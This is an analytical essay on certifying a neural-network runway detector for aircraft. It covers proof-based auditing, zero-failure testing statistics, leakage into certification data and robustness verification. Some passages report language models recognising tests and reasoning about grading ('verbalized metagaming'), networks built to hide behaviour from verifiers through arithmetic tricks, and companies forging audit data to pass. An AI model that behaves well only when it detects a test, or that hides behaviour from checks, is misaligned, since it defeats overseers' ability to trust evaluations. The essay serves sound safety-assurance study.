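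The proofs are becoming practical. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. These times cover one input of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Liang and colleagues calculated them by adding up separate benchmarks on synthetic values rather than timing complete proofs for real models. At 41 to 59 seconds per image, proving a result on all 3,488 of Xwing's certification images would take about two days, though a runway detector is a much smaller model.

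Liang and colleagues prove the score of a copy of the model whose weights have been converted to integers, because proving ordinary floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation. Unless the deployed system uses the same integer arithmetic, the proved score belongs to a slightly different model, which brings back the conversion problem. Liang and colleagues also caution that such a certificate does not guarantee a model's safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use.

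The amount of computation needed for verification still varies widely in other recent work. *Certified but Private* (2026) reports proofs that a robustness calculation was correct. For a network with two layers of 20 units, the calculation took about a tenth of a millisecond and the proof about 23 seconds. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied such proofs to DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model, but still described the process as computationally intensive. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a check that needs less computation, in which the verifier follows random paths from the output back to the input and tests whether each intermediate result fits the committed weights. Because this check covers only a sample of paths, it could presumably miss some errors.

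Unlike these proofs, a proof of training concerns where the weights came from. According to *ZKBoost* (2026), it establishes that the developer knows a dataset from which the stated training algorithm produces the committed model. A hash cannot show this, and the developer does not have to hand over the data, but the dataset may still be a poor one. A proof of training also takes far more computation for neural networks. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed 882 seconds to prove one round of training for a network with 10 million weights. At that rate, the 50,000 rounds behind Xwing's detector would take nearly 17 months to prove.

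### Updates

A certificate covers the version that the evaluator examined. The FAA expects developers of learned AI to collect data in service and train improved versions, but it requires safety assurance for each new version and acknowledges that this limits how often they can update. It wants assurance methods that are proportionate to the size of the revision, which is hard to arrange for a neural network. Engineers who change conventional software can trace which functions the change affects and concentrate their tests there. But if Xwing added one airport to its training images and trained again, nearly every weight would probably change, and an evaluator who treats the model as a black box would have no grounds for skipping any test.

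A new compiler, processor or camera could change the deployed system's output while the hash of the weights stays the same. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under EASA's guidance, any change to the inference platform or the development environment requires an analysis of which objectives the applicant must reassess, and the earlier approval does not carry over automatically. The same executable on the same computer might also start to fail if airports adopted new runway lighting. The FAA would handle this through the monitoring programme it already applies to aircraft in service.

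Certification based on a model's architecture and weights does not cover what the FAA calls "learning" AI. After the first adjustment in flight, the aircraft would be running an unverified model whose weights no longer matched the traced ones. Assurance would have to address the learning process itself, perhaps under new rules for active monitoring or repeated certification.

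## What passing the certification dataset shows about performance

If an evaluator runs the right executable on the certification dataset and finds no failures, that proves the claim about the score on those images. But the ceiling, which is 1 in 10,000 approaches for the runway detector, applies to the failure probability over the operational design domain. The score supports a statistical inference about that probability only if the images are a fair sample of operation and had no influence on the model.

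### No failures in n trials

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Solving for n gives the number of failure-free trials needed for a given ceiling.

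Durand and colleagues mention that Xwing's cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week with 35 aircraft. The last column of the table shows how long that fleet would take to fly the trials, at one approach per flight.

| Ceiling on the failure probability | Trials needed, all without failure | Time at 400 approaches a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 7 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 75 weeks |
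| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | About 14 years |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | About 1,400 years |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About 140,000 years |

The 95% figure describes the test. If an authority tested many detectors that each fail at a rate of exactly one in 10,000 approaches, about one in twenty would pass. The chance that a passing detector meets the ceiling is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good the submitted detectors tend to be.

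A good detector can also fail the test. One that fails once in 100,000 approaches, ten times better than required, would still have about a 26% chance of missing at least one runway in 29,956 approaches. An authority could agree in advance to allow one miss, but the applicant would then need about 47,400 approaches.

### Images, flights and approaches

If the detector missed no runway in Xwing's certification dataset of 3,488 images from 9 flights, and the images were independent trials, the upper confidence limit on its failure probability would be 8.6 in 10,000, nearly nine times the maximum the requirement allows. A result with no misses would still suggest that the simulator was harsher than real flights, because the simulator trials put the failure probability at 0.0058 per image, which would mean about 20 misses in this dataset. A dataset of this size can expose a poor detector, but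 it is too small to show that a detector meets the requirement.

The images are not independent, though, because consecutive frames of one approach show the same runway in the same light through the same camera. If haze hides the runway in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where each flight goes either well or badly throughout, the dataset amounts to only nine independent trials, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or 28%.

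The correct upper limit on the failure rate lies somewhere between 8.6 in 10,000 and 28%. Survey statisticians roughly correct for clustered samples by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. Here b is about 388 images per flight. A correlation of only 0.1 would reduce 3,488 images to the equivalent of 88 independent ones and raise the limit to about 3.4%. A dataset without failures gives no information about ρ, because it can't show whether failures cluster. Unless ρ can be estimated from another source, the cautious choice is to count flights instead of images.

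(Durand and colleagues count flights, not landings. If some flights included several landings, the dataset has more than nine approaches, but landings on the same day still share a camera and often the weather.)

What an image-level score implies for an approach also depends on how the misses cluster. Suppose the detector misses 0.58% of frames, and the aircraft copes as long as the detector finds the runway in at least one of five consecutive frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all five would be about 7 in a trillion. If every miss came from haze that lasted several seconds, the chance would be close to 0.58%, even though the image-level score is the same. Since the requirement is per approach, the simplest solution is to treat each approach as one trial and define beforehand what counts as a failure.

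### Ceilings that testing cannot reach

Seventy-five weeks of ordinary cargo flights would be a long but feasible test. Testing this way is not feasible for the ceilings on an erroneous latitude (1 in 10 million approaches) and an erroneous pitch angle (1 in a billion).

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the standard case against testing to such levels. The paper, from NASA's Langley Research Center, is about conventional software, but it treats the software as a black box, so its arithmetic applies equally to a neural network. A system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Reaching that first expected failure would take 1,141,550 years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would then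 give only a crude estimate of the rate.

They considered several ways around this problem, including testing faster than real time. They calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, could reach the same level after 16 days of testing. They thought this irrelevant to flight control, where inputs arrive ten or more times a second. Faster testing suits a runway detector better, since an evaluator can run stored images on as many computers as they like. At a tenth of a second each, 3 billion images would take one computer nine and a half years and a thousand computers three and a half days. But nobody has images from 3 billion independent approaches. A simulator can render them, though the result is then only as reliable as the simulator.

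Another approach is to fix each failure as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

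Redundancy can reduce failures, but the calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If three programs vote and each independently fails on one input in a million, the vote fails on about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Testing also could not confirm independence at the failure rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an analyst who took this as proof of independence would claim a joint failure rate over 300 times too low.

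Xwing's design relies on comparing the detector with other instruments. A camera and a radio landing aid fail for different physical reasons, so it is fairly plausible that their failures are independent. Two neural networks trained on the same images would be much more likely to fail together, for example in fog.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also examined very high dependability in 1993. The later *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them on what cannot be established for software at that level. It also notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, yet accepts that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the levels one can claim with scientific justification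 are "relatively modest".

Assessors usually have some evidence about a detector before they test it. An assessor who has none, and considers every failure rate equally likely, learns little from a clean run. After n trials without failure, the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. But suppose other evidence has already made the assessor 90% sure that the detector fails once in 100,000 approaches, leaving a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000. After 3,000 clean approaches, the probability of the higher failure rate falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The rule of three requires ten times as many clean approaches to support a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The reduction in testing depends entirely on the initial 90% confidence, which must come from evidence outside the certification dataset, such as records of how the developers built the detector.

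### What an average hides

Even a well-supported failure probability is an average over the operational design domain. Suppose the overall failure probability is e, and a slice of the domain, such as landings at dusk in rain, accounts for a share m of uses. If all the failures happen in that slice, the failure probability there is e/m. With e at 1 in 10,000 and m at 1%, the detector could miss one runway in a hundred at dusk in rain and still meet the ceiling. If m is no larger than e, it could miss every runway in the slice and still meet the ceiling.

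The certification dataset also supports only weak limits on the failure rate in small slices of the data. Of 29,956 clean approaches, about 300 would fall in a slice with a 1% share, which supports a limit of 1 in 100 there. For Xwing, the natural slices are its 65 airports. If they were equally busy, 29,956 clean approaches would include about 460 at each, and the limit for any one airport would be about 1 in 150. To show 1 in 10,000 at every airport, the fleet would need about 1.9 million clean approaches, which is more than 90 years of flying.

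Collecting more of the rare cases lowers the limit on their failure rate but raises the overall limit. Suppose there are 30,000 approaches without a failure, in a domain where fog has a 1% share. If the dataset matches the domain, the limit is 1 in 10,000 overall and 1 in 100 for fog. If the evaluator makes half of the dataset foggy and weights the results by the real shares, the limit for fog drops to 2 in 10,000 and the overall limit rises to about the same figure. Durand and colleagues ask for rare cases weighted by how often they occur, which allows this, but they do not say how many of each to collect.

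An average can also go out of date when conditions change. If no case becomes more than w times as common, the new failure probability is at most w · e, because the failure probability is a sum over conditions and each term grows by at most a factor of w. The hypothetical detector that fails only beyond 2 nautical miles reaches this limit exactly. If an operator's share of long-distance cases rises from 18% to 50%, w is about 2.8 and the detector's failure probability rises from 0.006 to 0.017.

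The bound is useful when the route mix changes, because the applicant can count flights and calculate w. It does not cover conditions that were absent from the domain, such as new runway lighting or a new camera, because w is then infinite.

Whether a dataset matches its domain is therefore a separate question. A two-year EASA research project examined data representativeness, generalisation guarantees and robustness as three separate subjects (EASA, 2024). Durand and colleagues suggest using statistical indicators and a "distribution discriminator", a program that looks for differences between a dataset and the domain it should represent.

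### When the certification data influence the model

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ gives the chance of no failures if the developers fixed the model's weights without knowledge of the test images. It doesn't apply if they trained on those images, because a network with tens of millions of weights can memorise 3,488 images and would then pass whatever its failure probability on other images.

Milder kinds of influence also matter. If the developers have 20 versions of a detector, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 approaches, any one of them has a 5% chance of completing 29,956 approaches without a failure. If their failures are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one version does so, and the applicant would submit that version. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon in which scientists test many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne until one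 passes the usual threshold by luck.

If the developers make all the versions before seeing any result, the authority can correct for choosing among them simply by dividing the 5% by k, the number of versions. For 20 versions, the requirement rises to about 60,000 approaches, only twice as many as for one, because the required number grows with the logarithm of k.

The correction fails when each version depends on earlier results, and Durand and colleagues' procedure allows this. The certification team runs the model and returns the results to the engineers "for approval or further developments". After a failed safety validation, the team could also tell the engineers the general characteristics of the failures. Durand and colleagues forbid retraining on the failed examples, to avoid fitting the model to the certification dataset. However, engineers can learn a lot about that dataset from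 a score alone.

A developer can raise a score on the certification dataset without seeing any of its images or labels. In an artificial example, a developer submits 1,000 programs that each toss a coin for each of the 3,488 images to decide whether it contains a runway. Each program scores about 50%. The developer learns every score, reverses the answers of the programs that scored below 50%, and has all 1,000 vote on each image. The vote will be right on about 67% of the certification images, but only half the time on new images. No serious company would do this on purpose, but repeatedly adjusting a model and resubmitting it extracts the same information more slowly.

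*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a partial remedy for this problem. The developer requests scores from an algorithm instead of using the holdout (the dataset set aside for checking results) directly. The algorithm compares the score on the training data with the score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much an answer can depend on any one record.

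*The Generic Holdout* summarises how many questions a holdout of n samples can answer reliably. The number grows exponentially with n if no question depends on earlier answers. If some do, it grows only in proportion to n without precautions, but with the square of n using the reusable holdout.

The reusable holdout does not suit a certification dataset very well. It needs a score on the training data, which the two artifacts do not include. It also adds noise to hide the influence of any single sample. One miss in 3,488 images changes the measured failure rate by 0.0003, three times the permitted failure probability, so noise that hid one miss would also hide the failure rate that the authority wants to measure.

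A cruder rule works better here. The authority answers only "pass" or "fail", stops at the first pass, and accepts at most k submissions. Whenever the developers prepare another version, every earlier answer has been "fail", so they could have planned the whole sequence in advance. The simple correction for k versions therefore applies again, and five attempts would require about 46,000 clean approaches. However, engineers would learn nothing from the dataset about why a version failed, and would have to find the fault in their own data.

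Neither memorising the images nor checking against them repeatedly leaves a trace in the two artifacts.

### An audit that certified only its own dataset

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in cryptographic audits, in which a company proves that its model reached a certain score without revealing the model. The proofs were sound, but the audits were weak because the company could see the audit data before it committed to a model.

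Luck and colleagues' running example is an insurer that wants to deny claims and still pass an accuracy audit. The model is a decision tree, which compares one feature of the input after another with a threshold until it reaches an answer. The insurer builds its training data from the audit data. It includes every audit case with the correct answer, then adds two altered copies of each case for every feature, one with that feature slightly higher and one with it slightly lower, and labels all the copies "deny". Luck and colleagues prove that an ordinary training program, run honestly on these data until every branch ends in a single answer, produces a tree that approves only inputs almost identical to an approved audit case. The tree answers every audit case correctly and denies nearly everyone else.

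Proving that the company trained the model correctly would not help, because it did. The fault lies in the data.

They then tested a version of the attack on six public datasets about people, on topics such as income, credit and employment. For each dataset, they set aside 30% of the records as fresh data and used 1,000 records as the audit set, or 500 for the smallest dataset. They varied the attack from fully honest to fully malicious and averaged ten runs. In the most extreme case they report, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data. A similar attack on fairness produced models that treated men and women almost equally in the audit but almost completely unequally outside it. The attacks also worked when the company knew only a small part of the audit data.

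Comparing the training data with the audit data did not reveal the forgery. Luck and colleagues added extra copies of the audit records to the training data, which made the averages and spreads of the two sets more similar. Two standard statistical tests then found no difference between the sets.

The result for neural networks is the most relevant to a runway detector, but it is weaker. On employment records, networks averaged 88.82% on the audit data and 69.83% on fresh data over ten runs. Luck and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and their proof covers only decision trees. The records are also tabular, while a detector works on images. Still, a gap of 19 percentage points would be far larger than a ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

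They also reviewed nine published audit schemes. Three were open to forged data, three more would be if auditors used public datasets as those papers suggest, and three resisted the attack. Even these three guarantee a property only on the data that the auditor checked. In *Training Under Challenge*, Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) make the same distinction for certificates of how well a training run minimised its error. Passing a fixed set of challenges is "only suite-relative", and a claim about the wider population needs separate evidence.

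An aircraft company has no reason to want a detector that fails in service, so it lacks the insurer's motive. But the same gap can arise by accident if someone splits the data carelessly or a well-meaning engineer adds the certification images to a training run.

### Keeping the data independent

Durand and colleagues propose a safeguard in which the certification team holds back part of each data collection. An authority can rely on this safeguard only if records show that the company followed the policy.

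If the authority holds the dataset, it no longer has to trust the applicant's access controls, but it must obtain labelled images from the applicant's camera on the applicant's routes, and new ones when either changes. The limits on reuse still apply, because the developers learn something from each result no matter who holds the images.

Luck and colleagues recommend that the company commit to its finished model before the auditor draws the samples, which is the order Liang and colleagues use for language models. For a runway detector, images the evaluator collected after the date of the model's hash would not have to be secret.

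Luck and colleagues calculate how many samples this takes. If the auditor accepts a measured error of up to t + δ, a model whose true error is above t + 2δ passes with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²). That probability is below 1 in 1,000 with 10,000 samples and δ at 2 percentage points, or with 40,000 samples and δ at 1 point. Those margins are fine for an insurer's accuracy, but much too wide for the detector. Reducing 2δ to 1 in 10,000 would take 1.6 billion samples. The bound requires so many because it covers any error rate, including rates near one half, where scores vary most. The zero-failure test would need about 73,000 samples at the same level of confidence.

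Each new version would need 29,956 new approaches, which would take 75 weeks to collect at Xwing's rate of flying. Once the developers have seen the images, they can train on them, but the authority cannot use them to judge a later version. Other options that Luck and colleagues list are cryptographic methods that hide the data even during the audit, and continuous checks on the inputs of real users. They leave the comparison to future work.

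If an applicant can afford only one flying programme for both training and certification data, an auditor can fall back on the training records. The auditor could compare flight numbers and times to find any landing that appears in both sets. Comparing image hashes is weaker, because a cropped copy or the next frame of the same approach has a different hash. The auditor also depends on the applicant to list all the training data it used.

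New test data do not help with some requirements. Differential privacy, for example, is a property of how a developer trained the model, and Luck and colleagues show that a company can weaken it just by copying some people's records several times before an otherwise correct training run. Their remedy does not cover this case, which they suggest would require proof that the training data were properly formed.

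### When a model can recognise a test

Fresh data drawn after the weights are fixed can still give a misleading picture of performance in service if they differ from the inputs the model receives there. The model is the same function in both cases, so any difference in its behavior must come from the inputs. For a runway detector, the likely source of the difference is the simulator, whose images may have cleaner edges or more regular textures than camera images.

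The problem is more obvious with language models, because test questions are often recognizable as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes findings on evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model can recognize when it is being tested. It also has a section on what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, where the model's written reasoning turns to how it will be graded or rewarded. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If a model behaves well whenever an input looks like a test, a thousand more tests of the same kind add almost no evidence beyond the first thousand.

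The difference between a model's failure probability in testing and in operation is limited by how well a classifier can tell test inputs from operational ones. Suppose a classifier receives one input, equally likely to come from testing or operation, and predicts which it came from. If the best possible classifier is right with probability ½ + a/2, the two failure probabilities differ by at most a. This is because, if the model failed more often in operation, a classifier could do better than chance by predicting "operation" whenever the model fails and "testing" otherwise.

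Durand and colleagues' distribution discriminator is a practical version of such a classifier. It can reveal a large mismatch, but guaranteeing a difference below 1 in 10,000 would require showing that even the best possible classifier is right no more than 50.005% of the time. Measuring one classifier's accuracy that precisely would take well over 100 million inputs, and no experiment can rule out a better classifier.

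Testing on the service's own inputs is easier. A cargo airline could install the finished detector on its ordinary flights, record its output, and let the pilots land without it. Every approach would then be a trial with the real camera at the real airports, and the mix of approaches would match the airline's actual flying. The trials would not cover conditions in which pilots don't fly, so an autonomous aircraft would have to avoid those conditions or rely on simulator tests for them.

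## What the weights allow one to prove about robustness

A test shows what a model does on the tested images. With the architecture and weights, an evaluator can also calculate what the model would do on every image close to a given one, including images that nobody has taken. Durand and colleagues expected their two artifacts to let an evaluator verify robustness, and they are right about robustness to small changes in an image.

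Model robustness is how stable a finished model's output is when its input changes, while algorithm robustness is how stable the training procedure's result is when the training data change. If mislabelling a few dozen images would have produced a detector that misses runways, algorithm robustness is poor, even if the detector the developers submitted works well.

### Proving stability from the weights

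Robustness is easiest to calculate for a linear model. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ plus a constant, the model reports a runway when the score is positive, and the score for one input is 2.5. A change of a given length lowers the score most when it points opposite to the weight vector (3, 4). That vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so a change of length r lowers the score by at most 5r. No change shorter than 0.5 can therefore flip the decision, but the change (−0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, lowers the score to zero and flips it. The proof covers the infinitely many inputs less than 0.5 away from the original, using only the weights and that one input, with no training data.

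The result depends on how one measures a change. If each input may move by up to ε independently, the score can fall by 7ε, and the decision is safe only for ε below about 0.36. For images, this means letting every pixel value shift by a few brightness steps.

Neural networks are harder because they contain nonlinear units, which usually replace negative values with zero. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1. One unit computes a = max(x, 0), another computes b = max(−x, 0), and the output is 1.5 − a − b. An evaluator wants to prove that the output is always positive. Bound propagation computes a range of possible values at each step. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so it can only show that the output is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the proof fails. The output is in fact always at least 0.5, because a or b is zero for every x.

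Splitting the problem into two cases, a method called branch and bound, makes the proof work. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and the output is at least 0.5. If x is negative, then a is 0 and the output is again at least 0.5. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed, and the leading programs get them by enclosing each unit's output between straight lines. Here a is never above (x + 1)/2 and b is never above (1 − x)/2. These two upper bounds add up to 1, so a + b is at most 1, which proves the property without any split.

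With n undecided units there are up to 2ⁿ cases. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) note in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that deciding every case exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all networks.

### How far the proofs reach

In 2023, Durand and colleagues considered such programs too slow for the networks that aerospace companies use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest contest between them. The organisers ran 13 programs on cloud machines of equal cost and limited each set of problems to six hours in total, which left 116 seconds for each collision-avoidance problem and 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 photograph. The table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

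| Problem set | Weights | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
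| Collins Aerospace image network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The number of weights is no longer the main obstacle. VGG16 is probably larger than Xwing's detector, although some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel to change. The Collins set has inputs closer to the size of a camera image, but all six of its properties were false, so the contest doesn't show whether any program could have proved a true property for inputs that large. In the problem set most like runway detection, the task was to determine whether at least one box predicted by a cut-down object detector would still identify the right object. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, on images only 52 pixels square.

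Researchers usually summarise such results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under small changes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to be easy to verify, on 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. One network was right on 83.5% of the images, and the verification program α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% against shifts of up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps in every pixel value. A wider network was right on 85.4%, but the program certified 60.3% and ran out of time on another 14.3%. The true figure for that network could be anywhere between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the unfinished attempts alone would take more than 16 days on one machine. When the developers trained for shifts of 8 steps, ordinary accuracy was about 57% and certified accuracy about 35%.

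Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. In the longer term, the organisers want to require each verifier to output a proof that others can check. An authority would then not have to trust the verifier.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. The evaluator makes thousands of copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. From the votes, the evaluator calculates a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. If p is above one half, the vote stays the same for every image within the radius

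R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The method works because moving the image a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the old and new clouds still largely overlap.

The bound p comes from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, often 99.9%. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, p is only about 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ.

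In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) applied the method to a classifier with 305 million weights, preceded by a denoising network with 552 million. This table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs, at two noise levels.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
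| 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

More noise lets smoothing certify larger changes to an image but lowers accuracy for small changes. Sun and colleagues train another network to choose the noise level for each image, and also use smoothing to certify that choice. On small photographs, certification took 22.6 seconds per image with their method and 14.1 seconds with ordinary smoothing.

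Smoothing certifies the vote over noisy copies of the input, not the original network, so the applicant would have to deliver a system that runs the vote on the aircraft. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured for ordinary smoothing, a vote of 100 copies takes about 0.14 seconds, roughly four times the interval between images from a camera that takes 30 a second. The guarantee also depends on the random numbers used to create the noise. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) show in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that a tampered generator can cause robustness to be misstated by a factor of up to 81 and still pass the standard American tests of randomness.

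### From one image to the next

Each certificate covers the neighbourhood of one image. If a verifier proved the detector stable around all 3,488 certification images, the authority would still have to infer from that sample how often the detector is stable around new images. The sample comes from nine flights, and the proofs would not add data from any other approaches.

Mangal and colleagues describe a way around this, in which every input is checked in service and the model declines to answer when the check fails. The verifiers in the contest are too slow for that, but a cruder calculation is fast enough. In the linear example, the score changes by at most 5 per unit of distance everywhere, not just around one input. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant. For a neural network, one can calculate an upper limit on the constant from the weights by multiplying the constants of the layers.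 The software on the aircraft then only has to check that the score exceeds this upper limit times the margin.

This guarantee covers every input, so it is the most that the weights alone can support. But the product over many layers is usually much larger than the true constant, so the model often refuses to answer unless its developers trained it to keep the constant small. Mangal and colleagues think such training is the most promising route. For a runway detector, every refusal would count as a missed runway, and only testing can show how often the detector would refuse.

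A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that an image an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. An evaluator therefore still needs correct labels, which come from the certification dataset.

### Distances and weather

The mathematical distances poorly represent the changes that occur in camera images. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 1 spread evenly over all of them changes each value by 0.0026, about two thirds of one brightness step. Thin haze that brightens every value by 10 steps moves the image by about 15, far outside any radius in the table above, so a certificate could hold for every image in the dataset and still not cover such haze.

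Some problem sets in the contest instead describe changes in physical terms. In one, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The problem set's designers put an image-generating network in front of the controller, so the combined network takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. A proof then covers a range of positions and surroundings, which is much closer to what an authority wants to know. The leading programs settled all 60 problems. But the proof concerns generated images, so the evaluator has to show that the generator is realistic, as with Xwing's simulator, and the generator isn't one of the two artifacts.

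Another set of problems uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to work out how each pixel can change when the camera moves. The proofs succeeded for almost all of them, but the camera movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas an aircraft on approach moves more than a metre between frames.

Researchers disagree about whether certifying distance-based robustness is worthwhile. Mangal and colleagues argue that it is a minimum requirement for critical uses, because a model that fails under tiny changes can hardly be trusted under larger ones. They defend distance as the available substitute for "looks the same to a person", which nobody can write down as a formula. They also see certification as the way to end the cycle in which each new defence lasts only until somebody finds a new attack. They argue that, at least in theory, a model can be robust without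 losing accuracy if images with different labels are far enough apart.

Cullen and colleagues answer that the word "guarantee" leads users to expect more than they get, which may result in "security theater". They write that rotating or shifting an image can defeat a certificate that holds for small pixel changes, and that an attacker who sees the certificates learns where to search. They concede that a partial guarantee can still improve security, but expect people to rely on it too much.

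Sensor noise, which occurs on every flight, is a bigger concern for a runway detector than attackers. A certificate covers noise that stays within its margin. Distance-based proofs can therefore expose a brittle detector and rule out failures from small noise, but an applicant needs other evidence for fog and glare.

### Proofs about arithmetic that no aircraft performs

Most verifiers prove properties of the network as a mathematical function, while the aircraft runs a rounded version of it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that an attacker can make the difference between the two arbitrarily large. The paper describes networks that detect how the computer does its arithmetic. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and a network can use the result to switch a hidden behaviour on or off. The verifier then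 examines a harmless function while the deployed program gives different answers. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable, and raising a verifier's precision doesn't help, because it still examines the ideal function. The order of the additions can also trigger the hidden behaviour, even when the number format is the same.

An aircraft company would not plant such a switch. Ordinary rounding matters to the company only where the proved margin is very small, but even the contest's organisers have struggled with those cases. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers reran every counterexample in one fixed software environment, though they accept that borderline results may still depend on that environment.

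One remedy is to prove a margin larger than any possible rounding error. For deep networks, however, the guaranteed error limit grows too large to use, as Geyer and colleagues found. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding error has a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding error in certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

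Another remedy is to verify the program that implements the network, including the arithmetic it actually uses. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight general-purpose program verifiers did on 912 such tasks. In the basic set-up, the verifier with the most correct answers solved 371 tasks but also reported 121 faults that did not exist. Another made no mistakes but solved only 162, running out of time or memory on the rest. Verifiers can therefore prove some properties of the deployed program, but only a small part of what they can prove about the ideal function. These proofs also require the program and the details of its arithmetic, in addition to the weights.

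### Changes to the training data

None of these methods can establish algorithm robustness, because training runs that differ in it can produce identical weights. Suppose a training procedure calculates one feature of each image, such as the contrast along straight edges, and sets a threshold halfway between the average for images with a runway and the average for images without. If the runway images have values 6, 8 and 10 and the others 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 8 and 2 and the threshold is 5, so an image with the value 5.2 counts as a runway. Without the image whose value is 6, the runway average would be 9 and the threshold 5.5, and the image with the value 5.2 would no longer count as a runway. With 3,000 images in each group, spread over the same ranges with the same averages, the threshold would again be 5, but removing any one image would move it by less than 0.001. The finished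 model is the number 5 in both cases, so nobody can tell from it how much the threshold depended on a single image.

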